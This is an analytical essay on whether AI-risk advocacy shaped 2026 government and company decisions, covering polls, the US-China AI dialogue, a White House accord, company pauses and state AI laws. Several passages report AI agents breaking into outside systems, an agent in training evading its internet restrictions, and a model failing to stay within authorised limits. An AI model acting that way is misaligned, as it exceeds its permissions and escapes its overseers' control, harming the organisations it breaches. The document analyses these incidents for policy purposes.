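Critics of AI risk advocacy say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three online experiments included more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants saw different accounts of AI's risks, and those who read dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about present problems.

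This is good evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about public opinion. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of attention to present ones. But governments have limited staff and parliamentary time, so they could still neglect present harms even if voters worry about both. The experiments also tested how people respond to accounts of the risk, not to the claim that scientists agree about it.

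Warnings of extinction may still be a poor way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that such warnings had not led to lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to connect extinction to their own lives. They recommended talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and reported that a message test on 1,063 people supported this. The researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, so they have a practical interest in the answer. People who say they are concerned also may not act on it by, for example, writing to a legislator or changing their vote.

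Given these two findings, advocates can warn about extinction without distracting people from deepfakes, but a campaign about jobs might attract more supporters while giving governments no reason to test models for loss of control.

### Scientists who take a side

Bengio advises governments on the evidence as co-chair of the UN Panel and, outside that role, asks them for licensing rules. Many scientists fear that this sort of advocacy damages their credibility. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher et al., 2017) reports an experiment in which 1,235 Americans each read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from plain information to support for particular policies. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. None of the statements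 reduced trust in climate scientists generally.

The result suggests that scientists can take policy positions fairly safely, but that the risk depends on the policy. It does not show what happens when a real scientist campaigns for years and opponents attack them for it.

Support for a political candidate is riskier. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans and told some of them that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who were told this trusted Nature much less and asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less, while Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. Bengio has asked for rules without asking people to vote for a candidate, so his position is closer to that of the fictional climate scientist. But if AI safety became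 one American party's cause, a call for licensing could start to look like an endorsement.

Both experiments measured the reactions of ordinary Americans. A diplomat who negotiates with Bengio knows more about him and may care more about whether his advice is useful than whether he is neutral.

### From public opinion to government decisions

By September 2026, the American public was more worried about AI than its government, which had taken little action. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55% said that slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same poll, 73% chose safe development over staying ahead of other countries.

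Other polls found similar concern, though the totals depended on the question. In an AP-NORC poll reported by Interfax, 64% of 2,140 American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders/Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules and would ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that 68% supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans.

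Opinion abroad was similar. Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico, and between 45% and 51% wanted to pause the development of more powerful systems. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports that many would risk their own country falling behind others if this made AI safer.

Governments may not follow such majorities partly because their own supporters are more divided. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue. Nearly half thought the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. Respondents also give up nothing by supporting a pause in a poll, and politicians may doubt that the issue will decide many votes.

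The polls are weak evidence that scientists' consensus changed public opinion. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. Either could have worried people who had never heard of the Singapore Consensus.

None of these experiments tested whether officials make different decisions after reading a joint statement by scientists. Advocates could run such a test. ControlAI, for example, could randomly choose which lawmakers to brief first in the next country where it works, then compare the two groups' statements and votes before briefing the second group.

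## What moved governments and companies in 2026

The best evidence for why governments and companies acted as they did in 2026 is the order of events and the reasons people gave, since nobody can run an experiment on a president or the head of an AI company. Washington had agreed to talk to Beijing about AI, and had asked developers for voluntary testing, before the public learned that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers that summer. News of the break-ins therefore can't explain those two decisions, even though the break-ins look like the obvious cause of what followed.

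| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic says it will not publicly release Claude Mythos, a model that has found unknown software flaws |
| 13–15 May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to government talks on AI |
| June | Trump sets up voluntary testing before release, and his government restricts foreign access to Anthropic's newest models |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, Anthropic discloses break-ins by its own models, and employees publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" |
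| August | OpenAI and Anthropic announce pauses in some of their work |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 20–25 September | OpenAI announces a wider pause after another incident |
| 25 September | The White House announces an AI incident channel with China |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 16–19 November | The US tightens chip controls, then Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
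| 3 December | US officials and the six companies set dates for carrying out the accord |

Besides the incidents, the decisions could have come from commercial and security interests, from views that company leaders already held, or from the advocates' documents and forums. Several of these causes may have contributed, but each should have left different evidence.

### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in May, before the July break-ins, so the break-ins did not cause it. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced the planned talks on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not yet formally announced them.

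*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) identifies Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos as the turning point. Treasury Secretary Bessent's reasons for talks with China support this. He wanted the two countries to agree on practices that would keep such models away from "nonstate actors", and his department was helping the 11 largest American banks fix weaknesses in their software. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he also said he did not think the talks would happen if China were ahead in AI. A security interest therefore explains the American decision well.

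China's reasons are harder to establish. Anthropic gave selected organisations, none of them Chinese, access to Mythos so they could strengthen their defences, and Amodei refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Beijing may have wanted talks partly because it had no other way to learn about the model. It also had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Trump. One economist said in November that stopping further American export controls was "very important for China", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

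The incidents better explain what the two governments discussed later. Bessent's reported remarks in May were about keeping models from non-state groups. Before the September summit, he said the risks under discussion also included uncontrolled agents, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. The White House then announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

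In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts linked the channel to the summer's events. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely reason to use it would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Those events included the attack on Hugging Face and Australia's report that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

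But Chinese experts had proposed such a channel before the attack. *China-US launch AI dialogue* (aisafetychina, 2026), from a newsletter, collected their views from around the time of the May summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wanted a way to communicate about AI incidents, because one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University asked for incident reporting and early warning that would also cover loss of control. The July attack probably made the idea more urgent.

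On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay that warned of loss of control and named Mythos as an example of the wider problem. It cited one of the advocates' documents, the International AI Safety Report, on how quickly AI was advancing. The essay appeared on the day the summit began, so it is unlikely to have put AI on the agenda, though the think tank could have given officials the same advice earlier. The think tank could also have cited the report to support a recommendation it would have made anyway.

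The big forums came too late to have started the talks. Bengio spoke to the Security Council two days before the White House announced the channel, but American and Chinese officials were already discussing one before the summit. Bessent attended Macron's meeting in Paris on 9 November. The next day he said the United States and China would exchange best practices for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he had already used the phrase "best practices" in May.

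### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. They did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

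The accord's text clearly reflects the incidents. The companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) discusses this promise alongside the companies' own disclosures of such incidents. Companies made no similar promise in Seoul in 2024.

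Commercial interests explain the accord's form. It is voluntary, and the signatories wrote of developing AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". Meta signed it despite having refused the EU Code. This suggests that Meta objected less to outside evaluation than to a regulator that could enforce it, though it also had other complaints about the Code. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn their promises into law one day, but a company that wanted to avoid regulation could easily accept that sentence because it doesn't commit anyone to supporting a particular bill.

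Company leaders also seem to have influenced the content. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally, according to the news agency ANI. He committed Anthropic to the first of these, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Seventeen days later, all six companies promised outside evaluation and regular meetings on safety standards.

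The meetings are a weaker version of Amodei's second step, because companies can improve their standards without slowing down. The Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied in mid-September that the industry did not need to slow down. He would hardly have signed a text that limited its pace. He later called the accord "a significant positive step".

The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but not the more distinctive ideas in the advocates' international documents, such as limits on self-replication or a list of prohibited behaviours. It should contain some of these ideas if those documents had shaped it. Unlike the EU Code, it does not list loss of control as a separate risk, although the companies did promise to monitor their models' "alignment", meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The term comes from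 safety research, but AI companies have whole teams working on alignment, so they could have introduced it to the White House without the discussions in Singapore or Geneva.

Even the outside auditor may have a simpler origin in ordinary corporate practice. Large American companies already have internal financial controls, internal auditors, an external auditor and a board committee that oversees them. The four layers closely match this arrangement, which executives and government lawyers would have known without reading the EU Code.

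*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described Trump's June order as an apparent response to cybersecurity risks, and the accord as a move in the other direction, toward what Trump called "self-policing". On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

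The government followed up at a meeting on 3 December, where officials and the six companies agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance. None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so it was too early to judge whether the accord had changed anyone's conduct.

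### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused

The clearest changes in conduct were the companies' pauses in training and testing. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, Axios reported. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

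OpenAI's September pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Both press accounts suggest that incidents caused the pause.

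Commercial motives can also explain these facts, because a company that expects lawsuits, worried customers or new laws has good reason to stop a risky experiment. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest training run, so its concern about safety had not stopped it from selling new products. But later that month it shelved the planned October release of a successor that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Giving up a release costs much more than briefly delaying training, so commercial caution alone explains this decision less convincingly, unless OpenAI feared that another incident would cost it even more.

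Pressure from Brussels may have contributed to the September pause, since the AI Office had sent its first information requests under the AI Act in late August. Those requests cannot have contributed to OpenAI's first pause, which the company announced in August, about a week before they went out.

Company leaders and staff had also been discussing a slower pace. The employees' letter came out in July, before any of these pauses, so it could have influenced them. Amodei's essay came out after Anthropic's pause, so it cannot have caused that pause, though he may have held the same views for months. But every one of these pauses followed an incident or an alarming test result, which suggests that such views were not enough on their own.

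The evidence that advocates directly influenced the companies is weak. Laboratories did not pause when the Future of Life Institute asked them to in 2023. The companies' reported reasons for acting in 2026 concerned their own agents and safeguards, not the institute's letter, the Global Call or the Singapore Consensus. OpenAI's policy on critical cyber capability may have played a part. Reuters reported that in August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level, and that it paused internal work that did not meet stronger controls. But OpenAI had published the first version of this policy in December 2023, before the Seoul commitments and almost two years before the Global Call.

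### Concepts and contacts prepared in advance

Advocates can make the more modest claim that years of statements and meetings may have given leaders ideas to act on and people to call, even if an AI incident or a new model's capabilities made them act. This is plausible, but it needs specific evidence that leaders used those ideas or contacts.

The phrase "pace the frontier" appeared in the titles of the employees' July letter and Amodei's September essay, and Altman repeated it when he agreed with Amodei. This is good evidence that an idea spread from employees to executives, or at least that both groups were part of the same discussion, but it is not evidence that international forums mattered.

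In Shenzhen, Xi said that China and the United States should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", as paraphrased in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This closely resembles what Bengio and his colleagues have asked for, but Chinese officials are unlikely to have learned the phrase from IDAIS. China's government used almost the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the month in which IDAIS first met.

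The incident channel resembles the emergency agreements that IDAIS scientists proposed in Venice in 2024, and their contacts with senior Chinese officials may have helped make the idea familiar in Beijing. But diplomats could easily have thought of it without the scientists, since Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

The best-documented unofficial meetings involved mostly security and trade experts. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held talks on AI and security since 2019. Xiao, who proposed a communication mechanism in May, is the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, and Brookings published MacCarthy and Schonander's arguments for the official dialogue. Some of the same institutions were therefore involved before and after the governments acted,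 but this does not show that anyone in government took the idea from them.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, ran another unofficial dialogue in October 2025, mainly about the digital economy. Its participants agreed that AI posed "systemic risks that no single country can address alone", according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026). Bessent gave his November speech to the same organisation, but that was six months after the decision to hold talks, and officials of both parties often give speeches on China to such groups.

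American and Chinese officials also discussed AI risk directly, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi met in November 2023 (White House, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, 2024). Researchers at Fudan University trace the present dialogue to that earlier one. MacCarthy and Schonander thought the Geneva meeting went badly because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Scientists who already know one another could help avoid that mismatch, but without a public list of advisers, it is unclear whether either government has used them.

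The claim of indirect influence is most convincing for the companies. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. OpenAI's founders had also discussed such dangers when they started the company in 2015. The views of company leaders and outside advocates developed together, so it makes little sense to treat them as fully separate causes. When Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, or OpenAI applied its policy on dangerous capabilities, each used ideas that safety researchers had worked on for years. But some of those researchers were the companies' own employees, and the work began long before advocates put more effort into international forums in 2025.

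The table applies the five levels of influence to each decision and, separately, to the advocates' probable part in it.

| Decision | Level the decision reached | Advocates' probable influence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agenda and text | Attention in Beijing, possibly some influence on the agenda | Fairly high that the 2026 forums did not start it, low about private advice |
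| White House accord | Text, with deadlines for later conduct | Attention at most through international documents, some text through ideas shared with companies | Moderate |
| OpenAI's September pause | Conduct, as reported by the company | No direct influence found, some indirect influence through company policies | Low, because the discussions were private |

Confidence in these ratings is limited partly because much of the evidence comes from people with something to gain. Bessent wanted credit for a diplomatic success, and OpenAI had reason to present its pause as responsible. An internal email or a former official's testimony could change any of the ratings. The timing is more reliable, and it shows that several events happened too late to have led to the decisions.

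### Talks without rules

The United States agreed to talks but still opposed general limits on AI. The day after the White House announced the incident channel, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has stressed human control.

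After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, but it rests on Bessent's account, and Xi's reported words were more general. In the same week, American diplomats at the talks on autonomous weapons were still opposing a binding treaty.

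The US government imposed binding measures when it saw a security advantage in them. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew the public one, Claude Fable 5. The government later lifted the order for Fable but kept Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, it tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. These measures had more immediate force than anything in the accord, but officials aimed them at foreign access rather than at the risk that a developer would lose control of its own model.

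Analysts disagree about how much more the dialogue could achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted it to lead to agreements limiting China's development of AI and placing modest limits on American AI. After the September summit, he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. MacCarthy and Schonander argue against negotiating any limits for now. They propose that each government share how it tests models and prevents accidents, and decide for itself what to do. This would be easier for Trump to accept, but it would not require either side to stop doing anything.

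The White House has not said which agencies will run the incident channel or what counts as an incident. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, whereas Triolo's example of unauthorised access would cover much smaller events. Triolo said both governments would first have to require large developers to report serious incidents at home, since officials cannot warn another country about an incident their own companies have not told them about.

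## Whether these venues drew effort from more effective work

An advocate who spends a year on a UN text cannot spend that year on a state bill. Some critics also argue that joint statements and UN meetings become a substitute for influence, because everyone who takes part can feel they have acted even though nobody has to change anything. Ting Dong made a version of this complaint in remarking that conference after conference had identified the same risks. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, said in Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* that the world is "much more fragmented" and that it is "much more difficult to reach consensus".

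### Four claims about substitution

The argument combines claims about cost, cover for inaction, the location of power and the motives of rival states.

International work takes staff time and money, and advocates already had many forums to attend before the UN Panel existed. Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* lists work at the OECD, the G7, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the African Union, among others. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) recommended holding the Global Dialogue within existing summits to reduce duplication, and the UN held the first one alongside another AI meeting. But advocates' published accounts do not show them ending national work to fund UN work, and some groups did both at once. In September 2025, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley helped launch the Global Call and was also supporting an AI safety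 bill in California.

Meetings may also give governments an excuse not to act, since a minister who has signed a declaration can tell voters that the government is dealing with the problem. Good evidence would be a government that postponed a rule and cited the UN process as its reason. The United States does not fit, because it openly rejected the process. Some governments that signed the Paris Call may fit better, but they might not have passed a law anyway.

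Defenders reply that a crisis leaves little time for drafting, so someone should have proposals ready. The National University of Singapore's *We Can't Wait for an AI Crisis Before Taking Action* calls for a blueprint for an international AI agency, and warns that voluntary commitments "cannot substitute for public authority". The events of 2026 only partly support this reply, because the White House accord seems to have drawn little on anything advocates had drafted for the UN.

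Better evidence supports the claim that decisions are made elsewhere. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to the UN Panel's report, as summarised in The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026). McNeil complained that the Panel identified this concentration but "fails to recommend reforms that would directly redistribute control". The Panel could answer that the General Assembly told it not to prescribe policy, but that answer tends to support critics who say the UN is the wrong place to seek rules.

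Smaller states gain a voice at the UN, as Barbados did at the Bridgetown summit, but that matters more to them than to an advocate trying to restrain a developer in San Francisco. The claim also tends to leave out the EU and California, which have made binding rules.

Rival states can use UN forums for their own ends, and Western governments suspected Russia of doing so with its draft resolution. The problem is older than the UN's AI bodies. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) described increasingly contentious leadership elections at the UN's telecommunications agency and expected similar divisions to spread to AI. Advocates can reply that rivals would use these forums even if safety researchers stayed away, and would then face less scientific challenge. But researchers have no vote, so they cannot stop a government from pushing its own text.

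Some critics also suspect that warnings about AI risk serve the companies that repeat them. An executive who signs a warning looks responsible, and rules based on the warning might burden smaller competitors. Chatham House mentioned concern about the "Big Tech lobby" at the Dialogue. Readers can check part of this suspicion against California's AI law, because the record shows which companies supported the law and which developers must comply with it.

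### From a veto to a law in California

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the Future of Life Institute had campaigned for. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and required developers to be able to shut their models down, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed. Newsom objected that SB 1047 was not based on evidence about where AI was heading. He asked three experts to study the subject: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment.

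State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, began 2025 with a much smaller bill, SB 53. It mainly protected whistleblowers and imposed no reporting or audit duties, which disappointed some safety advocates, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). At the time, the smaller bill could have looked like the kind of delay that critics see in UN meetings.

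The expert team published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill, but recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders evaluate models, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. Lawmakers then added disclosure and incident reporting to SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) said that the law built on the report's recommendations.

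Newsom had commissioned the report and so had a reason to credit it, which makes the law's wording better evidence of its influence. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, opens with findings that repeat several of the report's principles almost word for word. The experts had named whistleblower protections, "third-party evaluations" and public information as the key instruments of transparency, but the law's version of that sentence omits third-party evaluations. Lawmakers had also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to satisfy opponents. Developers must now describe how they use outside evaluators but do not have to hire any.

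Part of this wording goes back to the International AI Safety Report. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they "build directly upon" that report, and they used its "evidence dilemma" to argue for rules that make developers produce evidence, such as incident reporting. The law warns of catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", two of the Safety Report's three categories, and gives the same examples as the California experts: hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

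The California report and the EU Code also shared contributors. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung reviewed the report's draft, Anka Reuel helped write it, and all three were chairs or vice-chairs in the drafting of the Code. This is good evidence that international work can influence domestic work. The international work probably changed the arguments for the California law more than the duties in it, since Wiener had tried to prevent similar catastrophes with SB 1047 before the first full Safety Report came out.

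SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the main threshold in President Biden's order. Most duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute to the incident by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

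Anthropic supported the bill and wrote that it "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". This partly supports critics who think leading companies back rules that would change little of what they do. But several trade associations opposed the bill or asked for changes. Three complained that it spared smaller developers, and named the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small company with a powerful model. A law meant to protect large companies from small competitors would be unlikely to exempt those competitors from most of its duties.

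### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

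New York kept some stricter rules. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). California's lawmakers had removed a similar power from SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reported that the audit results must be published. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face later in July, after the signing, so the attack could not have prompted the law.

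| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
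| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Auditors in Illinois will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass. The EU Code instead calls for an outside evaluation of the model itself.

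Lawmakers in two other states used California's wording as well as its rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a statement of purpose almost identical to one in SB 53, and Illinois lawmakers used California's definition of catastrophic risk. The expert report written for Newsom may thus have influenced both states, though legislators there were already considering AI safety bills when it came out.

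### Whether a willing legislature made the difference

Scientists who worked on the California report helped produce a binding law within four months of its publication. None of the UN's AI bodies has created a binding duty for developers, and the EU Code is the only comparable success from international work. In both the EU and California, officials had asked the experts for help and had the power to act on their advice.

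A willing legislature is only part of the explanation, because California's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2024 and the governor vetoed it. The experts gave him the kind of evidence he had said he wanted, and Li's involvement may have reassured companies, since she had publicly opposed SB 1047. The lack of federal AI regulation also helped. Newsom's office said the law filled that gap.

The report might not have led to legislation without the groups that backed SB 53. Two groups focused on AI safety, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill together with an economic policy group. The Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and other risk-focused groups supported it. Russell urged Newsom to sign it, saying that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops, according to *What They Are Saying*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

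The resulting obligation was modest. Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue per violation, whereas the European Commission can fine a developer 3%. If leading companies already followed most of the required practices, as Anthropic wrote, the law may mainly stop them from dropping those practices later.

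### What state laws cannot reach

State rules can still affect developers elsewhere. Maggie Dougherty of Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market. Crowell & Moring wrote in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three states had created "essentially a national framework".

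State laws have limited reach. SB 315 applies only if a developer builds, deploys or operates a model at least partly in Illinois, so it would not cover a Chinese company that did all of this in China. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, including its armed forces. No state can negotiate an arms control treaty with China or ask to inspect a Chinese data centre.

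California's reporting duty also doesn't cover some events that safety researchers would want to know about. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a company's servers and hurts nobody could easily fall outside these categories.

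Congress could also override the state laws. In March 2026 the White House was urging it to do so, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that a presidential order against state AI rules does not cancel them by itself, though it makes lawsuits more likely. A campaign that wins in three states can therefore lose those gains in Congress, which is a reason to spend some effort there as well as on new states.

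### An illustrative break-even example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an advocacy group can spend its next year on either a domestic law or a UN agreement, at the same cost. Domestic work has a 10% chance of securing a law worth 1, which would not otherwise pass. UN work has a chance *p* of securing an agreement worth 5. The expected value is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 for domestic work and 5*p* for UN work, so the two are equal when *p* is 2%.

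The answer changes if one route helps the other. Other groups may be campaigning for the law anyway, and the UN work may give them better arguments, as the International AI Safety Report did in California. Call the resulting increase in the law's chance of passing *d*. Passing the law may also make an agreement more likely, because a government that has bound its own companies wants foreign ones bound too. Call that increase *r*. The routes are now equal when

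5*p* + *d* = 0.10 × (1 + 5*r*)

| Assumption | Chance the UN route needs |
|---|---|
| Neither route affects the other | 2% |
| UN work raises the law's chance by 3 percentage points | 1.4% |
| The law raises the agreement's chance by 10 percentage points | 3% |
| Both of these effects | 2.4% |
| UN work lowers the law's chance by 3 percentage points | 2.6% |

The last row covers the scenario critics describe, in which a UN meeting gives legislators an excuse to wait. This effect raises the required chance only slightly.

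Differences in cost have a larger effect. If the UN route in the example cost a twentieth as much as domestic work, roughly the ratio of CeSIA's budget request to the cost of the Future of Life Institute's American campaign, it would need only a 0.1% chance of success to offer the same value per dollar. But an agreement without the United States and China might be worth 0.5 instead of 5, and at equal cost the UN route would then need a 20% chance.
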